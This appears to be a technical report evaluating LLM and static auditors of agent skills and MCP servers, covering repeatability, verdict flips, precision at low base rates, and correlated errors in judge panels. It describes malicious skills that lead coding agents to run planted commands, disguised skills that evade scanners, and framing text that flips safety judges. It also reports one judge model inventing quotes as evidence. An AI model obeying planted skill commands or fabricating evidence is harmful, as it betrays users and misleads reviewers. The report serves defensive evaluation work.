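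A yes-or-no verdict would be more stable than these results suggest. An agent that searches a large codebase can overlook a flaw in one run and report it in the next without having judged it harmless. A skill is usually smaller, and any one of several harmful lines may be enough for a verdict of malicious, so the verdict could stay the same even if the auditor cited a different line each time.

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested whether models found a known flaw in each web plugin, which is closer to a verdict. No model gave consistent results across three runs, although Gemini came close.

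Findings with stronger support are more likely to reappear when the audit is rerun. In the Pillow study, all ten runs included 73.0% of the findings supported by several judgements within a run, but only 15.8% of those supported by a single judgement. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) gave models the same code five times and compared their reports with those of Snyk Code, the vendor's own analyser. Of the 158 distinct findings that matched Snyk Code, 134 (84.8%) appeared in every run, but only 14% of the others did. Matching Snyk Code doesn't prove that a finding is correct, and some of the other findings may be real flaws that Snyk Code missed. Both studies suggest that a finding that appears only once should be checked before anyone acts on it.

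Fixing part of the search in advance may make repeated audits more consistent. *AgentLens* (2026) audits AI agents by following a graph of paths through their code. When it kept this graph fixed and repeated the rest of the audit five times on the coding agent Aider, the number of confirmed vulnerabilities varied little. This evidence is limited because it covers one target and, as with ToFu, similar counts do not show that the runs found the same vulnerabilities.

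### Scanners of agent transcripts

Another related task, finding flaws in agent benchmarks, allows a comparison of repeatability with accuracy. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built model-based scanners that read records of agents attempting benchmark tasks and look for flaws in the benchmark, such as an answer that the agent could read from a file. The scanners score each transcript from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a clear flaw that affects the result).

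The study measures agreement with a weighted kappa in which the penalty grows with the square of the difference between scores, so a disagreement between 0 and 3 counts nine times as much as one between 0 and 1. For the scanner that looks for exposed answers, repeated runs of GPT-5.4 agreed with each other considerably more (kappa 0.740) than GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels (0.500). Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a kappa of 0.418 against human labels.

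Mohl and colleagues say they did not test repeat runs rigorously, and the human labels are also uncertain. Most disagreements with the scanners were between 0 and 1, where the evidence was often ambiguous. But some of the scanner's errors were clear, and running it again would probably repeat them. In one benchmark, which consists of conversations between an agent and a simulated user, GPT-5.4 misinterpreted the format and classified ordinary remarks by the user as leaked answers.

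### Verdicts that flip when irrelevant text changes

An auditor should also give the same verdict after a change that doesn't affect the right answer. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change anyway. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured it for safety judges, which decide whether a chatbot's reply to a harmful request is unsafe. This task is again related to skill auditing but different from it.

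The researchers gave eight judges 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, then added irrelevant framing text before or after each reply without changing the reply. Their flip rate counts only replies that the judge had classified correctly without the framing, so each flip is a new error. Two people checked a sample of 100 flips and confirmed that 90 were errors by the judge.

To separate the effect of framing from chance, Zhou and colleagues also had most of the judges read the original replies three times at temperature zero. The table shows each judge's highest flip rate under any framing and the share of replies on which it disagreed with itself:

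| Judge | Highest flip rate | Disagreement with itself |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, stricter prompt | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Keyword rules | 100% | 0% |

DeepSeek-Chat contradicted itself more often than any framing changed its verdict, so its flips could all be chance. Chance can't explain all of GPT-4o-mini's flips, because one framing flipped 19.9% of its verdicts and still flipped 18.2% when the researchers used the majority of three readings. A stricter prompt on the same model helped far more, reducing the effect of that framing to 1.7%.

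Llama Guard 4 and the keyword rules made consistent errors. Llama Guard 4's self-disagreement rate comes from framed replies, because the researchers couldn't repeat the original ones. The framing with the largest effect flipped 11.9% of its verdicts on all three readings, almost as many as on a single reading. A registry that tested only repeatability would have rated Llama Guard 4 highly.

The two largest effects among the language-model judges flipped no verdicts on malware and hacking content. That is encouraging for skill auditors, but GPT-4o-mini's result rests on only 17 replies, so its true flip rate on such content could be nearly 20%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the judges were most reliable when the harmful content resembled code and least reliable when it was prose. A malicious skill can contain either, so verdicts on its scripts may flip less often than verdicts on its instructions.

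### A test that separates the causes

A registry could measure how much each cause contributes by auditing every extension in a test set several times with each combination of prompt and model. With 200 extensions, three prompts, three models and five repeats, this would take 9,000 audits. At the GPT-5.4 costs that Yang and colleagues report, those audits would cost about $280 with skill-scanner, which makes one model call per skill, and about $5,000 with AI-Infra-Guard.

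The registry should give every audit the same files and evidence, record the model's version, and run the combinations in random order. If it ran all the audits with one prompt on Monday and all those with another on Friday, a change the provider made in between would look like an effect of the prompt.

The analysis codes a flag as 1 and a pass as 0, then divides the variance of the verdicts by source:

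- **Extension:** some extensions get more flags than others under every prompt and model.
- **Prompt or model:** one prompt or model flags more extensions of every kind, as a lower decision threshold would.
- **Combination:** a prompt or model changes which extensions get flags, or a prompt works differently on different models.
- **Repeat:** the verdict changes although the extension, prompt and model are the same.

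If an auditor flags an extension with probability p under one prompt and model, the variance across repeated runs is p(1 − p), which is half the probability that two runs disagree. If differences between extensions account for a large share of the total variance, the verdict depends mainly on the extension, though it may still be wrong. With only three prompts and three models, the estimates of how much variance prompts and models contribute will be rough.

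The same reasoning applies when a registry updates its auditor. Let D_old and D_new be the rates at which each version disagrees with itself, and let p_old and p_new be the probabilities that each version flags a given extension. The rate at which the two versions disagree with each other is then

D_between = (D_old + D_new)/2 + mean of (p_new − p_old)²

where the mean is over all extensions. Suppose the old version flags a skill with probability 0.8 and the new one with probability 0.9. The two versions disagree on it 26% of the time, of which 25 percentage points are chance and only one comes from the update. A registry that ran each version once would probably blame the update for nearly all the changed verdicts.

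McNemar's test shows whether one auditor flags more extensions than another. It uses only the extensions on which they disagree, comparing the number that only the first auditor flags (b) with the number that only the second flags (c). If the auditors have equal flag rates, b and c should be about equal. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if each of these extensions were equally likely to be flagged by either auditor. When b is 9 and c is 1, the p-value is about 0.02. When b and c are both 50, it is 1 even though the auditors disagree on 100 extensions, so the test can't measure agreement.

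Each extension should count once in this test, for example by using only its first run under each auditor, because repeated runs of one skill are not separate skills. If the registry has human labels, it can apply the test to malicious and benign extensions separately to compare the auditors' recall and false-positive rates. Zhou and colleagues used McNemar's test for their framings and adjusted the results for the nine comparisons they made for each judge.

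Confidence intervals should also treat the extension as the unit. One method, the bootstrap, draws extensions at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, keeping all the verdicts on each extension together. It recalculates the statistic for each of thousands of such samples, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Zhou and colleagues drew 5,000 bootstrap samples of their replies.

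The choice of unit can greatly change the estimated uncertainty. If an auditor flagged half of the 200 extensions and always repeated itself, its flag rate would be uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. Treating the 9,000 verdicts as independent would wrongly reduce this to one point. Skills from the same author or campaign should also stay together in the draw, since a registry learns little more from hundreds of near-copies than from one.

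## Whether the verdicts are correct

An auditor can repeat the same wrong verdict on every run, and two auditors can agree because they make the same mistake. Measuring how often verdicts are correct requires a reference standard, and very few studies have built one for skills from a real registry.

### Agreement and repetition without accuracy

Suppose auditors A and B each check 100 skills, of which 10 are malicious. On every run, both flag the same 12: 2 malicious skills and 10 harmless security tools that quote attack phrases in order to detect them. Their kappa is 1 and their verdicts are perfectly consistent across runs, yet both miss 8 of the 10 malicious skills, and 10 of the 12 flags are wrong.

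A third auditor, C, flags nine of the malicious skills, including the two that A and B caught. It also flags one harmless skill that A and B passed. Its recall and precision are both 90%, but its kappa with A is only 0.08, about the same as the kappa between SkillSpector and ClawHub's static rules. A registry that chose auditors by how well they agreed would keep A and B and drop C.

When auditors answer the same question, disagreement sets a minimum for their errors, but agreement sets no maximum.

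### The Monash audit of ClawHub

The best evidence from a real registry comes from Xiong and Zhang at Monash University, who compared three of ClawHub's scanners with human labels. They started with the 61,990 skills, crawled in June 2026, that they had used to compare the scanners with each other. To ensure that the annotators read the same files the scanners had checked, they kept only the 276 skills whose latest version matched an archive from 20 March and whose files all had the same size and hash.

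At least one scanner had flagged 122 of the 276 skills. Xiong and Zhang grouped these by which scanners had flagged them, and the other 154 by how many signs of privileged abilities their text contained. They sampled 180 skills, 80 flagged and 100 not, with at least one from every group. In the results, each sampled skill counts for the number of skills it represents. For example, if a group of 20 skills contributed 10 to the sample, each would count twice.

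Two annotators, with seven and five years of experience, labelled all 180 skills independently and without seeing the scanners' output. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on 69 flags and 111 passes. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed before the discussion, so readers can't tell how contested the labels were.

These are the weighted results, with 95% intervals in brackets:

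| Scanner | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61.06% (52.86–70.17) | 67.40% (56.14–78.15) | 18.72% (13.29–23.93) |
| Static analysis | 21.67% (16.53–27.27) | 74.84% (57.25–91.94) | 4.62% (1.45–8.03) |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19.44–31.08) | 50.74% (38.92–62.55) | 15.46% (12.28–19.05) |

The annotators flagged skills that needed human review, which does not mean the skills were malicious. The language-model scanner caught 61% of these flagged skills, but the audit did not measure what share of malicious skills ClawHub catches.

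The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills (39%) needed review, so a scanner that flagged skills at random would have a precision of about 39%. This is almost exactly the lower end of VirusTotal's interval. VirusTotal's flags were only weakly related to the annotators' concerns, as expected of antivirus engines that look for known malware.

The language-model scanner discriminated best, with a d′ of 1.17, compared with 0.90 for static analysis and 0.35 for VirusTotal. Static analysis caught far fewer skills mainly because its threshold is much higher. If the bell-curve model holds and that threshold were lowered until static analysis wrongly flagged as many skills as the language model, its recall would rise to about 50%. The precision of static analysis looks higher than the language model's, but the intervals overlap too much to rank them.

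Among the skills that no scanner flagged, 24.16% by weight, or about 37 of the 154, still needed review. All three scanners therefore missed roughly a third of the skills that the annotators would have flagged.

The intervals account for sampling error but not for annotators' mistakes, and Xiong and Zhang acknowledge that the labels depend on how readily people escalate a concern. The 276 skills are also an unusual group, because they exclude every skill created after the March archive, which is more than half of the June registry, and every older skill updated since then. Xiong and Zhang apply their estimates only to these 276 skills.

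### Which language-model scanner the audit tested

Xiong and Zhang don't name the language-model scanner. It could be either SkillSpector or ClawScan, which gives the registry's final verdict, but the evidence points to ClawScan.

According to OpenClaw's documentation, ClawHub's public interface can return three scan results for a package version: one from VirusTotal, one from static analysis and one marked as LLM analysis. These match the three statuses in the audit. The scanner in the audit flagged 37% of the 61,990 skills, which is closer to ClawScan's rate (38%) than to SkillSpector's (49%) in the snapshot that Koc and colleagues took on 31 May. It also labelled one skill malicious, whereas SkillSpector's results in that snapshot were all clean or suspicious.

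That single malicious verdict is also the weakest part of the match, because ClawScan had given 206 malicious verdicts three weeks earlier. ClawHub may have removed or hidden most of the skills that received them before the June crawl, but this is a guess.

If the scanner was ClawScan, the model was almost certainly OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By 31 May, GPT-5.5 had produced 99.6% of the verdicts in the registry, and in July OpenClaw still listed it, set to high reasoning, as the production judge. OpenClaw must have audited older skills again, because ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) page shows a verdict by the smaller GPT-5-mini from 2 April, after the audited skills had last changed.

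Under this identification, the 61% is the recall of the whole pipeline rather than of a language model working alone, because ClawScan reads the other scanners' reports. The annotators' question also suits ClawScan well, since OpenClaw's "Review" status means much the same as the annotators' flag.

### Why benchmark scores run higher

Yang and colleagues reported in June 2026 that their skill scanner with GPT 5.5 caught 99.0% of the malicious skills in SkillTrustBench, their own laboratory's benchmark, and wrongly flagged 18.7% of the benign ones. The language-model scanner in the Monash audit wrongly flagged benign skills at the same rate, but it caught 61% of the skills that needed review on ClawHub.

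The two tests used different programs and measured different things, so the gap has several possible causes. One is that the scanner and the benchmark define danger in the same way. SkillTrustBench draws 5,520 cases from 62,652 marketplace skills and sorts threats into nine categories, which the current scanner also uses to report its findings. An attack that the laboratory didn't think of would be missing from both. OpenClaw also uses part of SkillTrustBench to test proposed changes to ClawScan, which could eventually inflate ClawScan's scores on it.

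Benchmark attacks can also be easier to detect than real ones. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, a March 2026 paper, tests a code analyser called SkillFortify on 270 malicious skills. SkillFortify caught 250 of them, all by pattern matching, and its more advanced data-flow analysis found none of the other 20. These results give little evidence of how well it would catch attacks that need closer reading. Behavioral Integrity Verification provides a more direct comparison. With Claude Opus 4.6 as its judge, it caught 96% of the malicious skills its researchers had generated but only 64% of the real ones.

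The benign half of a benchmark can also be too easy. SkillFortify raised no false alarms on 270 benign skills, but the researchers had generated these skills to contain no malicious behaviour. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) itself points out that skills from real installations would be a harder test, because legitimate skills routinely run other programs and use the network.

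Some researchers choose the decision threshold using the same skills on which they report results. *SkillSieve* (April 2026) tests scanners on 55 malicious and 335 benign skills. The first stage of its own scanner flags any skill that scores above 0.3, and the lowest-scoring malicious skill in the benchmark scores 0.35. Its perfect recall on those skills was therefore certain in advance, and a new malicious skill could easily score below 0.3. Perfect recall is also easy to achieve if false alarms don't matter. Another scanner in the comparison caught all 55 malicious skills but flagged 91.6% of the benign ones.

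The people who build a benchmark often test their own auditor on it. *AgentTrap* (2026) reported these results in May for skills designed to test particular kinds of harm:

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged, of 91 | Benign skills flagged, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap's own LLM judge | 80 | 2 |
| SkillScan with a language model | 50 | 4 |
| MalBench with a language model | 44 | 3 |
| MalBench, static rules only | 31 | 7 |
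| Cisco's scanner, static rules only | 26 | 5 |
| VirusTotal | 0 | 0 |

AgentTrap's judge may be the best of these, but its developers knew what the attacks looked like. The other two scanners that use language models caught only about half of the same skills. A benchmark can also make an auditor look worse than it is, as with VirusTotal, whose antivirus engines had probably never seen these files.

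*MaliciousSkillBench* (August 2026) pools 9,740 distinct skills from 13 public collections, which reduces the dependence on any single source. No type of detector did well at both catching malicious skills and passing benign ones. Trained models caught most malicious skills but flagged too many benign skills of unfamiliar kinds, while off-the-shelf scanners raised fewer false alarms but caught far fewer malicious skills. These results are much closer to the Monash results than to the near-perfect scores on single benchmarks.

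A benchmark's attacks also stay the same when a scanner improves, whereas real attackers can adapt. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that existing scanners catch far fewer malicious skills when attackers disguise them. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills on ClawHub that the registry had not blocked, two of which installed programs that steal data from Macs. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Recall can't be calculated from these five misses, because nobody knows how many other malicious skills remained.

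### What a perfect score on a small test can show

SkillVetBench's judge reportedly made no errors on 78 malicious and 22 benign skills. Even if those skills were typical of a registry, the sample is too small to rule out a fair number of errors on other skills.

Suppose an auditor's true miss rate is m. The probability that it catches all of n malicious skills is (1 − m)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

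m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

For 78 malicious skills, the bound is 3.8%, so the judge could miss about 4% of malicious skills and still have had a 5% chance of a perfect test. For 22 benign skills, the same formula gives a false-positive rate of 12.7%, or about 13%. (Hossain and colleagues' own limits are slightly wider because they use two-sided intervals.)

Only the bound on the miss rate is tight enough to be useful; the one on false alarms is too loose. In a registry of 10,000 mostly harmless skills, a false-positive rate of 12.7% would mean about 1,270 false alarms. SkillFortify raised no false alarms on 270 benign skills, which puts its upper bound much lower, at about 1.1%, but that bound holds only for generated skills like the ones in the test.

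A larger test reduces the uncertainty from chance, but it doesn't correct for attacks that are too easy or benign skills that are too plain. If a benchmark repeated one simple attack 10,000 times, the confidence interval would be very narrow, but the auditor's recall on other attacks would still be unknown.

### How rare malicious skills make most flags wrong

With recall r, false-positive rate f and a share p of malicious skills, an auditor's precision is

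precision = rp / [rp + f(1 − p)]

In the May snapshot of ClawHub, ClawScan rated 206 skills malicious, about 0.3% of the total. If exactly those skills were malicious, an auditor with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would catch about 196 of them and wrongly flag about 3,362 others. Only about 5.5% of its flags would be correct.

The result depends heavily on how many malicious skills there are, and the estimates vary widely. *ClawdPwned*, a security audit of 2,556 public OpenClaw skills, identified 49 as likely malicious, while Koi Security's February audit found a much higher share. Benchmarks contain many more, so that researchers can measure recall without collecting a huge number of harmless skills. The test set in *SkillGate* (2026), a July paper, has 150 hand-crafted malicious skills and 1,500 real benign ones. The same auditor would have these precisions:

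| Set of skills | Malicious share | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub, by ClawScan's verdicts | 0.3% | 5.5% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 1.9% | 27% |
| *SkillGate*'s test set | 9.1% | 66% |
| Koi Security's audit | 11.9% | 72% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | 77% | 98% |

The auditor is equally good in every row, so a registry can't use a benchmark's precision figure to predict what share of its own flags will be right. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over better if the registry's skills are similar to the benchmark's. F1 has the same weakness as precision. For example, an auditor that flagged every skill in *MaliciousSkillBench* would have an F1 of about 0.87.

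The true share of malicious skills on ClawHub is unknown. The 0.3% figure comes from silver labels, and if ClawScan misses many malicious skills, the real share is higher. The gap between 0.3% and Koi's 11.9% may also reflect the removal of malicious skills since February and the registry's rapid growth.

At a share of 0.3%, an auditor with 95% recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.29% for half of its flags to be right. To demonstrate a rate that low with 95% confidence, it would have to audit more than 1,000 typical registry skills without a false alarm. With GPT-5.5's rates on one of *SkillScreen*'s test sets (72% recall and 0.7% false positives), only about one flag in four on ClawHub would be right. The same problem arises in registries of ordinary code. Xiong and Zhang cite a study of PyPI in which malware detectors could not meet administrators' demand for almost no false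 positives.

This doesn't contradict the 67% precision in the Monash audit, because malicious skills and skills that need review have different base rates. Malicious skills are rare, but about 39% of the skills in that audit needed review, so a flag that means only "needs review" has a good chance of being right. Problems arise when someone takes the same flag to mean that a skill is malicious. In the May snapshot, blocking every skill that ClawScan flagged would have removed about 120 other skills for each one it rated malicious.

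### Precision by type of finding in an MCP census

A single precision figure can also hide large differences between types of finding. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from an August 2026 snapshot of the public MCP registry. The scanner, which uses 31 text patterns and no language model, reported 4,719 findings.

To learn how many were real, Kraishan drew 42 findings from each of seven classes of weakness, with at most one per server, and mixed the classes together before labelling so that a run of similar cases wouldn't shift the standard. One person labelled all of them under written rules and counted any undecidable case as a false alarm:

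| Class of finding | Correct, of 42 | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency without a fixed version | 39 | 0.93 | 0.81–0.98 |
| User's access token forwarded to another service | 33 | 0.79 | 0.64–0.88 |
| Server open to the network without authentication | 30 | 0.71 | 0.56–0.83 |
| Web requests to unchecked addresses | 30 | 0.71 | 0.56–0.83 |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 16 | 0.38 | 0.25–0.53 |
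| Excessive authority | 10 | 0.24 | 0.13–0.39 |
| Command injection | 7 | 0.17 | 0.08–0.31 |
| All classes | 165 of 294 | 0.56 | 0.50–0.62 |

The scanner did well on weaknesses visible in a single line, such as a dependency with no fixed version. It did badly on those that depend on what the program does elsewhere. For example, a line that builds a command is dangerous only if text from outside the program can reach it, and pattern matching can't trace where the text comes from. Language-model auditors might do better on these weaknesses because they can read the surrounding code, but the census didn't test one.

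The overall precision of 0.56 gives each class equal weight, but some classes are far more common in the registry than others. When each class is counted once per affected server, servers open to the network without authentication account for more than half of the findings. Weighting each class by the number of affected servers raises precision to about 0.68, which is a better estimate of the share of the scanner's warnings that are real.

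Kraishan corrects the census using the precision of each class. The scanner found signs of command injection in 1.06% of servers, which the correction reduces to 0.18%. The figure for servers open to the network falls proportionally much less, from 9.57% to 6.83%. The scanner detected no tool poisoning, but its patterns could miss less obvious attacks, so this result shows at most that openly worded ones are rare.

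The same labelling included 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two of them (1.7%) contained a real weakness. The scanner had passed about 244,000 files, so if the 120 are typical, it overlooked weaknesses in about 4,000. That is close to its 4,719 findings, many of which were false alarms. The interval on this miss rate runs from 0.5% to 5.9%, or about 1,200 to 14,000 files. The sample is too small to determine the scanner's recall across the whole registry, which Kraishan treats as unknown.

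## Combining several auditors and human reviewers

A registry that doesn't trust any single auditor can run several and combine their verdicts. The argument for such a panel has three steps:

1. Every auditor makes errors.
2. Different auditors make different errors.
3. So a vote among several auditors makes fewer errors than one auditor does.

Every auditor tested on a realistic set of skills has made errors, so the argument depends on premise 2.

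### What a majority vote can gain

Suppose three judges each miss 20% of malicious skills, and the registry blocks a skill if at least two of them flag it. The vote misses a malicious skill when two or three judges miss it. If their errors are independent, the probability of that is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The vote misses 10.4% of malicious skills, about half as many as one judge. But the result depends on how the judges' misses overlap:

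| Overlap between the three judges' misses | Malicious skills the vote misses |
|---|---|
| No two judges miss the same skill | 0% |
| The misses are independent | 10.4% |
| All three judges miss the same skills | 20% |
| Exactly two judges miss each missed skill | 30% |

In the last row, each pair of judges misses a different 10% of the skills. Each judge still misses 20%, but the majority vote misses 30%, so a vote can do worse than every one of its members.

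### Whether language models make different errors

Most of the evidence on premise 2 is discouraging, though it comes from tasks other than skill auditing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure doesn't carry over to verdicts of malicious or benign, because two judges who are both wrong about a skill always give the same verdict. The relevant measure for those verdicts is how often both judges are wrong about the same skill.

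In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by the majority of 100 human annotators counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. On a second set of sentences, the best member was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the panel.

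The title's "two effective votes" comes from a standard formula for correlated measurements:

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 2.18 effective votes. A registry could never get more than about 2.6 effective votes by adding more judges with this correlation.

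Newer models do no better on this measure. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only 1.4 effective votes. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, their majority vote scored 68%, below the judges' average of 71%.

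In the same study, two judges' errors were no less correlated when their prompts differed in style. Mixing strong and weak models did more to make errors independent, since the errors of frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. But weak judges also make more errors. A mixed panel of eleven judges did better than the three frontier judges on the safety dataset (71.3% to 68.0%) and worse on the other dataset (91.5% to 93.3%).

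Yang and colleagues traced the errors of six detectors used to audit skills to their causes. Of the findings they examined from false alarms, 36% came from flagging credential access or the reading of local settings, and every detector that raised false alarms made this mistake. But the main cause differed between detectors. AI-Infra-Guard's false alarms came mostly from code that looked exploitable, while those from SkillSpector's model pass came most often from a mismatch between a skill's description and its behaviour. These counts only suggest that skill auditors' errors overlap, because two detectors can share a cause of error without failing on the same skills.

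Across all the models tested, the detectors' model-based modes missed malicious skills 1,243 times. In about three quarters of these misses, the detector had identified the malicious behaviour but then underrated its severity or dismissed it. A vote would lose those findings because it counts only each detector's final verdict of "safe". A panel that pooled its members' findings before deciding might catch some of these skills.

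### SkillSieve's jury

SkillSieve, a scanner with three layers, has its judges share their evidence when they disagree. It processes a skill as follows:

1. Fixed rules score the skill's text, code and metadata. A skill with a low score passes.
2. One model, Kimi 2.5, answers four separate questions about each remaining skill: whether its instructions match its stated purpose, whether it needs its permissions, whether it conceals anything, and whether its files are consistent with each other. A weighted sum of the four answers determines whether the skill goes to the jury.
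3. Three models from different companies, GLM-5.1, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, each read the skill and the evidence from the earlier layers, then vote. A unanimous vote is final.
4. If the jurors disagree, each one reads the others' evidence and votes again.
5. SkillSieve accepts a unanimous second vote, or a two-to-one vote for "malicious". It treats a two-to-one vote for "safe" as malicious for the time being and sends the skill to a person.

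The last rule reflects a judgement that missing a malicious skill costs more than delaying a harmless one. *SkillSieve* reports these results on 390 skills whose labels people had reviewed (the last row is calculated from the published counts):

| Stage | Malicious skills flagged, of 55 | Benign skills flagged, of 335 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 55 | 106 | 34% |
| Fixed rules and four questions | 55 | 28 | 66% |
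| All three layers | 52 | 5 | 91% |
| All three layers, with a plain majority vote | 51 | 2 | 96% |

The jury reviewed only skills that the earlier layers had flagged, so it could remove flags but not add them. It removed 23 of the 28 remaining false alarms but also cleared three malicious skills.

Most of the improvement came from having a second opinion rather than from voting. The jurors agreed in the first vote on 76 of the 83 skills they received, so any one of them would have given the same verdict on those skills. In the second vote on the other seven, the jurors were unanimous on three and voted two to one for "safe" on four.

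One of these four, grok-scraper, was malicious. Its description looks harmless, but it contains settings that disguise an automated browser. A plain majority vote would have passed it, while SkillSieve's rule held it and the three benign skills for human review. The plain vote has the higher F1, at 0.944 compared with 0.929, because F1 counts the three benign skills as false alarms even if the reviewer later clears them. This makes F1 a poor way to compare rules that involve a person. If the reviewer clears those three and blocks grok-scraper, SkillSieve's rule catches one more malicious skill than the plain vote and blocks no extra benign ones, but it requires four reviews.

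The three malicious skills that the jury cleared bear on premise 2. Any dissent in the final vote would have sent them to a person, so all three jurors must have voted "safe" on each. Across the 55 malicious skills, 11 of the jurors' 165 votes were wrong (6.7%). Independent jurors with that error rate would all miss the same skill about once in 3,400 malicious skills, but these jurors all missed the same skill three times in 55. A simple majority vote would have missed four of the 55 (7.3%), which is no better than the average juror.

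These numbers are small, and the second vote is meant to increase agreement, so the final votes overstate how much the jurors agreed at first. The published counts don't show whether the jurors agreed on the three missed skills from the start. If they agreed only after reading each other's evidence, the discussion removed a disagreement that a person could have resolved and left an error that nobody would check.

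### A panel of three model families

Judges that disagree a lot can still produce a good majority label. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* planted malicious commands in skills and gave the skills to two coding agents, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code. A panel of small open models from three families then read 5,629 transcripts of what the agents did. Each judge decided whether the agent had committed to running the planted command or confirmed running it. The panel therefore judged the agents' behavior, not whether a skill was malicious.

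| | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Runs flagged by Llama-3-8B | 96.9% | 94.8% |
| Runs flagged by Mistral-7B | 87.8% | 22.4% |
| Runs flagged by Gemma-2-9B | 95.5% | 72.3% |
| Runs flagged by the majority | 95.5% | 71.6% |
| Fleiss' kappa among the judges | 0.51 | −0.06 |
| Kappa between the majority and a person, on split votes | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The judges agreed moderately about Gemini CLI, whose transcripts usually contain a plain statement that it will run the command. Qwen Code more often mentioned the command and then went on with its task, and on those transcripts the judges agreed no more than by chance. To check the majority label, one of the researchers labelled 220 runs on which the judges had split, without seeing their votes. The majority label matched the researcher's on 93.6% of them.

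The flag rates explain how a panel with no agreement could be so accurate. Llama flagged nearly every Qwen Code run and Mistral flagged few, so they must have disagreed on at least 72% of the runs, leaving Gemma to decide. The panel's accuracy mainly shows that Gemma judged these transcripts well. With a different third judge, the same voting rule could have produced a very different exploitation rate.

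The study assumes that the panel's errors occur only in split votes. But its check of 20 unanimous runs found one error, on a Qwen Code run, so the judges could also be wrong when they agree. The check was too small to estimate how often this happens.

When the researchers gave the split votes to a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, its labels for Qwen Code matched the person's less well than the majority's did (kappa 0.59). It tended to judge whether the attack had succeeded, although its instructions were to judge whether the agent had committed to it.

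### Checking the quoted evidence

Each judge on this panel had to quote lines from the transcript to support any claim that the attack had succeeded. In early runs, one judge invented quotes for most of the successes it claimed. The researchers therefore added a program that discards a claim unless at least one quoted line appears in the transcript. Because models and agent programs often change the formatting, the program also accepts a quote that shares six consecutive words with the transcript. It counts the discarded claims separately, which shows how often each judge makes up evidence.

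A real quote can still fail to support the claim. Some judges quoted an agent saying it did not run the command as proof that it did run it. A second rule rejects a claim if all its verified quotes are refusals of this kind.

A third rule corrects errors in the vote. In some transcripts the agent clearly committed to running the command, but Mistral and Gemma voted no and outvoted Llama, sometimes while quoting the sentence that contained the commitment. The rule searches for such commitments in transcripts that contain no refusal and changes the label to a success. It relabeled 67 Qwen Code runs as successes, which raised Qwen Code's exploitation rate from 71.6% to 74.0%. The estimate based on human labels was 70.9%, with an interval from 65.6% to 75.7%. The rule corrects real errors, but the overall rate was closer to the human estimate without it.

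A registry could easily apply the quote check to skills, since the text to search is the skill itself. But the check works only on flags, because a judge that labels a skill safe has no line to quote. The check can therefore remove false alarms but can't catch an attack the judge missed.

### Three decision rules

A registry with three judges can block a skill if any judge flags it, block it if a majority do, or act automatically only on unanimous verdicts and send disagreements to a person. The table compares these rules on a registry of 10,000 skills, 30 of them malicious, assuming the person is always right. Each judge misses 20% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones, so a single judge would miss 6 malicious skills and wrongly block about 500 benign ones.

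In the "half shared" rows, the three judges give identical verdicts on a random half of the skills and decide independently on the rest. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.5, slightly below the 0.56 measured for the three frontier models.

| Rule | Judges' errors | Malicious skills missed, of 30 | Benign skills blocked | Skills for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag blocks | Independent | 0.2 | 1,422 | 0 |
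| Any flag blocks | Half shared | 3.1 | 960 | 0 |
| Majority blocks | Independent | 3.1 | 72 | 0 |
| Majority blocks | Half shared | 4.6 | 285 | 0 |
| Disagreement goes to a person | Independent | 0.2 | 1 | 1,435 |
| Disagreement goes to a person | Half shared | 3.1 | 250 | 718 |

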